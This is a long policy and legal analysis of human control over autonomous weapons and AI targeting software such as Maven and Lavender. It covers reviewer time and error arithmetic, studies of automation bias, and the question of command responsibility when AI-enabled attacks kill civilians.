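Tracking means that the weapon's behavior changes when the reasons for and against attacking change. A family beside the target is a reason to hold fire. If the munition breaks off for cars but not for a covered trailer, it tracks that reason only in part. If it would still attack after the tank's crew had climbed out with their hands up, it doesn't track surrender at all. Tracing requires a person who knew about these limits, such as a brigade commander who had read the test results and understood what the software missed. A signature from someone without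 that knowledge would not be enough.

Neither condition requires a radio link, so a munition could in principle be out of contact and still under meaningful human control, provided that it responded to the right things and someone understood it. Many other definitions are stricter. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on Ekelhof and others to list four common elements: trained and well-informed operators, a way to intervene with enough time to use it, predictable and reliable behaviour, and accountability throughout the weapon's life. The second element is missing after 14:12, because nobody can intervene.

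Nayak and colleagues try to quantify this for cyber weapons. They score understanding, prediction, override, time to intervene and later auditing, and give override the most weight, at 30%. An override that needs a channel which may be unavailable gets half marks, so the munition could score at most 0.85 out of 1, even with full marks for everything else. The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian, and is 0.875 when that chance is 85%. The munition would fail there, but it could pass in a desert that hardly anyone crosses. The weights are illustrative and no court has adopted them, but it is sensible for the pass mark to depend on the place.

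Hepworth and colleagues, who mostly work at Australian universities, would replace control with meaningful human command. They argue that it makes little sense to build machines to act alone and then require a person to supervise each action, especially when an enemy will attack the communications link. Their model is mission command, a tradition dating back to the Prussian army, in which a superior states the purpose, sets limits on risk and lets subordinates work out the rest. They would treat the machine as one of the subordinates and make the whole unit, people and machines together, answerable for what it does through its shared rules and controls.

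An earlier version of the idea, which Devitt proposed in 2023, is closer to the invented order. Under it, people write instructions in advance for a range of situations, an approach inspired by the directives patients leave about their medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues give a fictional example in which an unarmed robot vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed and to report back, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle asks for permission, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without permission. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it.

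A sensible human driver would do that, but a munition that worked the same way might detect a tank just outside its area at 14:21, fail to make contact with anyone, and attack because this served the mission's purpose. A commander can approve a detour while it is still under way, but if the tank turned out to be a bulldozer, a message at 14:30 could not undo any deaths.

| Event | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human command |
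|---|---|---|---|
| The operator approves a tank at 14:09 | Met | Met | Met |
| The munition searches alone from 14:12 | Met on Horowitz's reading | Not met if someone must be able to intervene; otherwise depends on tracking and tracing | Met, because the order delegated this |
| It attacks beside the covered trailer | Arguably met, because people used their judgment before launch | Not met, because it ignored a reason to hold fire | Unclear: it kept to the programmed limits but defeated the commander's intent |
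| It attacks a tank just outside its area | Not met | Not met | Possibly met, if the attack served the intent |

The last row shows the biggest disagreement, and there meaningful human command is the wrong standard for a weapon. A commander could repair it by letting the munition take initiative only to hold fire, based on its understanding of the purpose, and never to go beyond the area, the time or the list of targets. Hepworth and colleagues could accept this, since they want firm constraints on what machines do. They also concede that mutual trust, which mission command relies on, doesn't really exist between a person and a machine, and that machines only partly meet its requirements for shared understanding and grasp of the commander's intent.

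By the Pentagon's definition, which the paper quotes, the Harpy is a fully autonomous weapon that has been successfully deployed. The paper's claim that such a weapon would be difficult to name is therefore less convincing.

Annett and Giordano, who also write about command, reach the opposite conclusion about the link. They want a human to immediately evaluate and approve any designation of a target or attack on it, so under their rule the munition would have to break off at 14:12. They accept that this takes time, and think the better judgment is worth the delay. The rule would have saved the family in the trailer, but it would also have given the enemy an easy way to disable every munition in the valley.

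The tracking condition is probably the most useful of these ideas for a commander writing an order. Unlike the word "appropriate", it suggests specific things engineers can test, such as whether the munition breaks off its attack for a tractor, a white flag or a child on a bicycle.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The invented order starts with a person who sees a reason to attack. The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, its official procedure for deciding what to fire at, now also foresees AI starting the action while people monitor it. According to NDTV, the doctrine's new chapter on the future says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

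In the valley, this could mean that software watching the road spots the tanks and launches the munitions, while an officer looks on and can intervene. The brigade commander would have to write the order as a standing permission, perhaps days earlier, without knowing who would be on the road. Software might also check for civilian traffic, unless the order reserved that check for a person. People probably can't monitor such a system well even with a working link, and after 14:12 they couldn't monitor it at all.

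The doctrine acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply any. It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, while noting that algorithms work at a scale and speed far beyond human capacity. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking.

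They also expect AI to improve targeting by checking whether data from several sources agree. Some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public maps, which could flag an anomaly for a person to review. Using AI only to flag possible problems with a target is much safer than using it to start the attack.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The official was describing the present, so the reply is compatible with the new chapter, which is about the future. It is harder to reconcile with the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, unless the official didn't count the gun's software as AI.

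A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions significant and said they took several years. The document is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the newest public edition is from 2018. Officers will presumably write orders under this doctrine, so the missing guidelines matter more than the predictions about future wars. Those guidelines could usefully start with lists of target types, time limits and the ranks that may change them.

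### The British rethink

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain needs "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries won't care about having one.

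The newspaper presented this as ministers re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets. Carns insisted that it was consistent with existing policy, and the policy indeed doesn't say that a person must choose each target. He noted that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Britain told the UN in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any, but it defined them as weapons without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. By that definition, the munition in the valley might not count as fully autonomous, because a brigade commander set its limits and remained responsible for them.

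British ministers have nonetheless described the policy in stricter terms. In a House of Lords debate in April 2024, the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, said Britain would always have context-appropriate human involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*. But involvement doesn't guarantee control. The invented order arguably provides context-appropriate human involvement, yet it fails most definitions of meaningful human control once the link is gone.

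A senior military official warned in a London lecture in December 2025 that machines were "already hunting humans" in Ukraine, and the government began reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems in February. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. She said removing them could put significant pressure on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and protecting civilians.

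Britain's defence plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. Britain is also building a Digital Targeting Web, a set of linked systems meant to speed up decisions about targets. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, compares it with Ukraine's DELTA, which Ukraine's government credits with supporting up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

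British officials disagree about how much the web will change. The UK Defence Journal describes a report in which one senior policymaker called modern targeting policy "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. The written policy may well look the same, but an officer with 43 seconds per strike would have much less chance to apply it.

The official wording had not changed by early December 2026. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with context-appropriate human involvement and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force. Neither Pollard's reported answer nor Carns's interview makes clear who could take the human out of the loop. In the valley, the brigade commander did it with one line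 about a lost link. If Britain wants that option for exceptional circumstances, it should decide which rank may write such a line and how many minutes it may stay in effect.

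## Whether officers can check an AI recommendation in the time they have

When software only recommends targets, commanders don't have to decide in advance what it may attack by itself, but an officer may approve a bad recommendation for lack of time or evidence to check it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March post by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East. Cooper promised that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and added that AI can turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Both statements may be true, but finding a target faster doesn't reduce the time it takes to learn who is inside a targeted building.

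Directive 3000.09 does not cover AI decision support software, which also gets less scrutiny than weapons do. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lighter scrutiny, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, to the mistaken presumption that a person is still really deciding.

### From sensor to strike

Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 people now use Maven, up from about 50,000 in January. In March the deputy secretary of defence, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Palantir, the company that builds Maven, says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

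Suppose Maven flags a warehouse as a missile store. The display details below come from Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, and the rest of the example simplifies ordinary targeting procedure.

1. A satellite photographs the warehouse, and other sensors pick up trucks and radio traffic nearby. Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources.
2. Image-recognition software identifies the trucks as missile carriers and draws a yellow outline around the possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.
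3. An analyst compares the picture with other intelligence and nominates the warehouse as a target.
4. A program called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes an aircraft or launcher and a munition.
5. Staff estimate the likely civilian harm, and a lawyer advises.
6. An officer with the authority to do so approves or rejects the strike.
7. After the strike, staff assess the damage.

The approving officer comes in at step 6 and mostly sees what the earlier steps produced.

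| What the officer sees | What the screen may leave out |
|---|---|
| A yellow outline around the warehouse | How often the software outlines ordinary warehouses |
| Blue outlines around protected places | A school that nobody has entered in the database |
| Several sources that agree | Whether they all go back to the same photograph |
| A recent image | What has changed since the satellite passed over |
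| One recommended weapon | A slower option that would put fewer people at risk |

It is becoming harder for officers to judge what agreement between sources means. In March, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven would start sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to military commands by June, according to Tom's Hardware. An officer who checks a recommendation against one of these reports may only be comparing one program's output with another's.

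### Agents that prepare the options

On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon announced the Agent Network, a set of AI programs, or agents, that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The network is built on Palantir's Maven technology, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies software to coordinate the agents. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses include "predictive targeting", with people in supervisory roles.

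If the agents search 10,000 reports and present three options, they have already discarded everything else, and the commander may have no idea what they left out. The Pentagon's usual assurance that its AI doesn't select targets by itself is true here only in the sense that a commander has to choose one of the options.

An officer can check a yellow outline by looking at the picture inside it. Checking an option from the Agent Network takes longer, because the officer needs to know which reports the agents read and how they reached their conclusion. In its announcement, the Pentagon promises rigorous testing and oversight but doesn't mention whether commanders will be able to see the agents' sources or reasoning.

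Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports a theoretical argument by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, that language models must make things up when a task needs more computation than they can perform. Agents can reduce this problem by passing hard calculations to ordinary software, so the practical doubts in the article are more serious. Illia Pashkov, who runs a company in the field, warned of a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme said that keeping track of how every agent performs was a major challenge. Defense One adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

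### A list of 585 names

Checking matters most when the software is looking for something rare. Suppose an army screens 10,000 people in a district, of whom 100 are fighters. The software finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

- Fighters on the list: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Others on the list: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- Total: 585 names, of which 90, or about 15%, are right

In general, if p is the fighters' share of the people screened, s the share of fighters that the software finds, and f the share of other people it wrongly flags, then

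share of the list that is right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is only 1%, so civilians outnumber fighters by so much that the software lists far more civilians than fighters, even with a small error rate. A salesman could truthfully say that the software finds 90% of fighters and clears 95% of civilians. An officer who heard this might well assume that each person on the list was about 90% likely to be a fighter.

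One officer would need 3.25 hours to check the list at 20 seconds per name, but 97.5 hours, or more than twelve eight-hour working days, at ten minutes per name.

Suppose the reviewer removes 80% of the false names and mistakenly removes 5% of the true ones, which is probably much better than anyone could do in 20 seconds. The list would still have 99 false names and about 86 true ones, so more than half the people on it wouldn't be fighters. For the list to be 90% right, the reviewer would have to remove 98% of the false names. The reviewer also can't recover the ten fighters the software missed, because they were never on the list.

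Decisions made before the review can improve the list's accuracy more than the review itself. If other intelligence first narrows the search to 1,000 people, including all 100 fighters, the same software flags 90 fighters and 45 others. After the same review, about 90% of the remaining names are fighters. Commanders can also require a higher score before the software lists anyone. If a stricter setting found only 70 of the fighters but wrongly flagged just 1% of the others, the list from the original, wider search would shrink to 169 names, 41% of them fighters before any review.

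### Experiments on soldiers

Critics of these systems mostly worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats it as the chief danger when people and machines work together. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed.

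*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most relevant American evidence. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under who had done the same task in 2022.

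In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those rates are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is the more common error. The cadets' figure is probably misleading. It comes from 516 trials, but if 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and four in nine of those rounds included AI advice, there would have been about 524 trials with advice in total. The 516 therefore seem to include nearly all of them, even those in which a cadet had already given the right answer. Those cadets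 agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to switch, so their trials shouldn't count as aversion.

The finding on automation bias is more robust, though training may not explain it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice rounds while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The gap in automation bias remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove what caused it.

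A bigger difficulty in applying the result to Maven is that in the easier rounds the cadets could catch the AI's mistake by looking carefully at the wings and tail, whereas an officer can't tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to a militia. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the software didn't flag it.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The difference disappeared when the information was more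 detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to computers. It is weaker evidence that they check properly, because approval rates don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the recommendations. Officers who approved 95% of human recommendations and 90% of the software's would count as averse to algorithms by this measure, even though they approved nearly everything. Volunteers in an experiment also lack the fatigue and time pressure of an officer ten hours into a shift with 400 names left to review. Shereshevsky himself asks readers to treat the result with caution.

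### Older evidence

The aircraft task came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. According to Kahn and colleagues, older research on automation found that people made more of these mistakes with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for Maven, officers will become worse at noticing the software's remaining errors as it improves.

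The best-known military case involves the Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23 an American battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for a radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry blamed, among other things, the software's overly broad definition of such missiles, the crew's training and a probable failure of the Tornado's identification equipment. On April 2 a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system wrongly classified the jet as a ballistic missile.

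Officers can also err by trusting a computer too little. In 1988, the missile cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. A commander who only tells officers to be more sceptical of computers could therefore get more people killed.

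### Officers who approve what they don't trust

Officers may approve a system without believing in it. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. Most were majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents (Lushenko, 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). He used a convenience sample, so it doesn't represent the whole military.

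Each officer read one of five scenarios and rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5. Four scenarios differed in whether AI helped with battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine supervised it. The fifth was a baseline that specified neither. Compared with the baseline, trust in AI for strategic decisions was 18.8% lower under machine supervision and 10.5% lower under human supervision. Support for it was 18.3% lower under machine supervision.

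Oddly, support for battlefield AI under machine supervision was about 6.5% higher than in the baseline group, and officers supported this use significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they don't like, since army and navy plans depend on it.

The officers may simply have judged that unreliable battlefield AI was better than none, as a soldier reasonably might with a radio. But their support is still a problem for anyone who relies on distrust as a safeguard. These officers already doubted the technology, so teaching them about automation bias wouldn't obviously make them reject more of its recommendations.

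Lushenko described a follow-up study in which officers' trust in AI depended on features such as a non-lethal purpose, precision and human oversight. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of his later work, some groups of military personnel he studied trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how to use and supervise it.

### Lavender

One dispute over checking concerns Lavender, software the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to the NZ Herald, it gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had allowed strikes expected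 to kill up to 20 civilians for one junior Hamas operative. Responsible Statecraft repeats this claim in arguing that the people involved were "simply laundering algorithmic decisions".

The Israeli military replied that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal for Jewish lawyers and jurists, likewise maintains that AI hasn't changed the military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. The NZ Herald reports that an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, but also that several officers had long been concerned about the technology.

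Researchers disagree about the 20-second figure. *Black Box Warfare* repeats it in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders accepted.

If they are right, the moral question moves up the chain of command to whoever decided how high a score had to be. A lower threshold would have put more civilians on the list, however long analysts spent on each name. The military's reply that analysts must verify each name doesn't settle the matter either, because they may not have time to do it. Records of how long analysts spent and how many names they rejected would be much better evidence than either side's description of the process.

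A longer check would have been feasible. Ten minutes on each of 37,000 names comes to about 6,200 hours, which 26 officers could work in a month of eight-hour days. If no name got a ten-minute check, a shortage of time can't be the only reason.

### The dispute over speed

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The strike on the school in Minab had already made targeting errors a political issue. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of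 AI-enabled decisions.

Six days later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised the same speed at a conference that Harper covered. He said Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, and called the result "magic on the battlefield".

Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. Checking each for ten minutes would take 57 hours of work a day, or eight officers working eight-hour shifts. On the opening day, Maven reportedly helped process 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Checking that many at ten minutes each would take 21 officers, though Responsible Statecraft asserts that people can't verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day.

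Ten minutes may be far too little time to check a building where people live. But if Maven saves as much work as its supporters believe, the military has staff to spare for longer checks. With Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed 2,000 in 2003. If a tenth of the people freed up went back to checking, they could spend about an hour and a half on each of 1,000 targets a day. Most of the time pressure on reviewers therefore comes from staffing decisions made by senior leaders.

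Some targets leave officers little time. A missile launcher, for example, may drive away or fire within minutes. Stanley's figures don't separate such targets from buildings that planners had studied for years, or include how long officers spent on each target. Both numbers would help settle whether officers have time to check a recommendation.

Shereshevsky thinks the scale of targeting is a deeper problem than bias. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have always left many such targets alone, partly because they couldn't find or reach them all. He imagines a human team that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Even if every target is lawful, attacking them all could cause enormous destruction. He and the lawyer Yuval Shany have considered stricter rules for strikes that use this software, such as presuming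 a strike illegal if expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number.

Software can also change which targets an army attacks. Foot soldiers were easier for Lavender to find than senior commanders and came to dominate the lists, according to RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*. An officer who checks names one at a time would not notice this, so someone senior has to review the whole list.

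### What would make the check better

A minimum review time is the simplest remedy. A commander could require ten minutes for each person or occupied building, with an exception for targets that are about to attack. The rule is easy to audit because the software can record when an officer opens and approves a file, but an officer could comply by leaving the file open without checking anything. The rule should therefore also require the officer to consult at least one source that the software didn't use, and to note what it showed. If no such source exists, spending more time on the same information won't help much.

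A second reviewer can help more if the two reviewers are independent. The table shows several arrangements applied to the invented list, with ten minutes for each check.

| Arrangement | Names left | Share that is right | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 585 | 15% | 0 |
| One reviewer | 185 | 46% | 97.5 |
| Two independent reviewers | 101 | 80% | 128 |
| Two reviewers, where the second catches only 20% of the remaining false names | 160 | 51% | 128 |
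| One reviewer, after intelligence narrows the search to 1,000 people | 95 | 90% | 22.5 |

In the two rows with a second reviewer, the officers do the same amount of work but end up with very different lists. A second officer who looks at the same screen and knows a colleague has approved the name will tend to miss the same things. The second officer should see different evidence and not know the first officer's decision. Even then, about 20 people on the list aren't fighters. Narrowing the search works better than either kind of second review and takes less work, but it depends on intelligence that an army may not have.

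Showing officers how uncertain the software is seems like an improvement, and the Pentagon is asking for it in some new systems. A recent request for software to track missile and space threats calls for "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds and preferably two, according to Navy Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Such alerts are better than the dashboards Scherrenburg describes in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, which only show green for each part of a system when it is ready.

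Officers pay attention to such information. West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. But the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often, so the label was no reason to trust it more. A confidence score is useful only if someone has checked it against actual outcomes. In the invented district, a display reading "90%" would be dangerous if it referred to the share of fighters the software finds, because the officer needs to know that only about 15 of every 100 people it flags are fighters.

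Explanations carry a similar risk, because a persuasive one can lead an officer to accept a bad target. In the Israeli experiments, they also made people less averse to the software and more thoughtful about its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that displays work best when they prompt users to verify the output independently, and that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) make the specialists who fit AI into an organisation responsible for ensuring that users can interpret and question a display. Maven has 100,000 users, so this is a lot of work.

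Training probably helps too, though the West Point results don't prove it. Officers should learn the arithmetic of rare targets, which takes an afternoon, and practise on cases where the software is wrong. Training won't help much if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault then lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures.

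A commander can also measure how well the reviewers catch errors. Airport security staff occasionally see fake images of weapons on their X-ray screens, and their managers record how many they catch. A military could do the same by adding the files of 50 known civilians to a list of 585 names. If the reviewers approve 30 of them, the commander knows the check is failing and can add staff, slow down or narrow the search. The software would have to block any attack on the people in the test files, and the commander would have to be willing to stop approving real names until the results improved.

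## Who answers when an AI-enabled attack goes wrong

Suppose the loitering munition in the invented valley kills the family in the covered trailer, even though the crew, the operator and the brigade commander all did what seemed reasonable at the time. There are several legal ways to hold people responsible for deaths in war, but the best-known ones require a crime, and it isn't clear that anyone in this case committed one.

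### Command responsibility

Under command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. The leading case is the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines late in the Second World War. His troops murdered civilians on an enormous scale, above all in Manila. Prosecutors didn't prove that he had ordered the killings, and his lawyers argued that American attacks had cut him off from his units. A US military commission sentenced him to death in December 1945 for failing to control his troops, and the Supreme Court let the sentence stand. In dissent, Justice Frank Murphy objected that the Americans had done their best to wreck Yamashita's communications and were now condemning him for losing control. A commander could raise a similar objection if enemy jamming cut the link to a munition.

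Later courts made the rule more precise. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, has these elements for military commanders:

1. The commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish them.
2. The commander knew that the forces were committing crimes or were about to, or should have known in the circumstances. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used the phrase "had reason to know", which requires some information that pointed to the crimes.
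3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.
4. The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

The knowledge test is harder to meet for civilian superiors, such as defence ministers, than for military commanders. Prosecutors must show that the civilian superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

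The United States has not joined the court, and its own trials have sometimes required more to convict a commander. At the 1971 court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the judge told the panel that Medina could be held responsible for the killings only if he had actually known about them. The panel acquitted him.

### Why the rule fits a machine badly

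The responsibility gap arises in law because command responsibility makes commanders liable only for crimes their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack on them. If soldiers launch an autonomous munition at tanks and it hits civilians instead, the soldiers did not intend to attack civilians, and the munition has no intent in the legal sense. The brigade commander therefore has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

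The knowledge element is also hard to apply. A commander who launches enough munitions should expect some wrongful attacks, but the same is true of artillery, and courts don't treat that expectation as knowledge of a crime. The duty to punish doesn't fit either, although a commander can ground the remaining munitions until engineers find the fault.

Judges would probably refuse to treat an AI-enabled weapon as a subordinate, because the Rome Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy.

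None of this protects a commander whose subordinates misuse a weapon. An operator who deliberately draws a drone's search area around a crowded market has committed a crime, and a superior who knew and did nothing can be held responsible under the ordinary rule of command responsibility.

### The commander's own decision to use the weapon

Prosecutors don't need to prove that a subordinate committed a crime if the commander's own choice was criminal. In May 1995 Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed at least seven people. The Yugoslav tribunal found that the rockets, fired from near their maximum range, could not hit particular targets in a city. It convicted Martić of attacking civilians even though the defence pointed to military targets in Zagreb.

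This precedent is easy to apply to autonomous weapons. An officer who launches a munition over a farming village, knowing it can't tell a tank from a tractor, has made the same kind of choice, and the munition's autonomy would be no defence.

The case of the brigade commander in the valley is different because the munition had tested well and the mistake was a search limit set a few minutes too long. That looks like poor judgment or, at worst, carelessness, which is not a war crime. Courts disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough to convict. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted it for attacks on civilians, but judges at the International Criminal Court have generally required more. Most accidents with autonomous weapons will probably fall below both standards.

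### Dereliction of duty, and who gets the blame

Military law also punishes people who neglect their duties, even if they meant no harm. In an American court-martial for dereliction, prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it.

Unpredictable software doesn't necessarily excuse anyone when an attack goes wrong. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that civil negligence law requires people to guard against foreseeable kinds of harm, even if they couldn't foresee exactly how the harm would happen. They include autonomous weapons among the AI agents they discuss. On this reasoning, an officer who fields a machine known to behave unexpectedly can't use surprise at its behavior as a defense.

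But people can be charged with neglecting a duty only if they had that duty, so vague orders tend to protect the people who write them. The order in the valley required the crew to check for civilian traffic before each launch, and the crew did. It didn't require anyone to keep checking, so nobody neglected that. If the brigade commander had ordered a new check every three minutes and a way to act on it, there would be someone to charge.

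Precise orders tend to leave the people who carry them out open to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public blame fell on them.

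Something similar has happened in the military without AI. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The air force court-martialed only one person, a captain aboard a radar plane, and he was acquitted. An officer who spent 20 seconds checking a name that Lavender had wrongly flagged would be an equally convenient defendant, even if a general had set that pace.

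### Officials and makers

The officials who approve a weapon are further from the attack but know more about the weapon's faults. They commit no crime if they sign after reading clean test results. Signing despite a report that the munition ignores covered trailers is arguably dereliction, but of the three officials who sign at senior review, only the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs is subject to military law. The other two are under secretaries, civilians who are usually punished by dismissal, and only if the defence secretary or president wants to remove them.

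Suing a weapon's maker rarely works in the United States. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, passengers' families sued the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law bars claims arising from combat. The Supreme Court has also given contractors a defence if they build to reasonably precise government specifications and warn the government of the dangers they know about. That defence may be weaker for an AI product that a company designed by itself, but the bar on combat claims would still apply.

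The Pentagon can still use contracts to hold makers accountable, by demanding fixes or switching suppliers. That requires both sides to agree on what the product is supposed to check, and they apparently did not agree on this at Minab.

### Making the state pay

A state answers for what its armed forces do, and autonomy changes very little about this. Nayak and colleagues explain that a military's conduct is its state's conduct, whatever carried out the individual action. Failing to take feasible precautions is enough for a breach, even without proof that a particular person intended to kill civilians.

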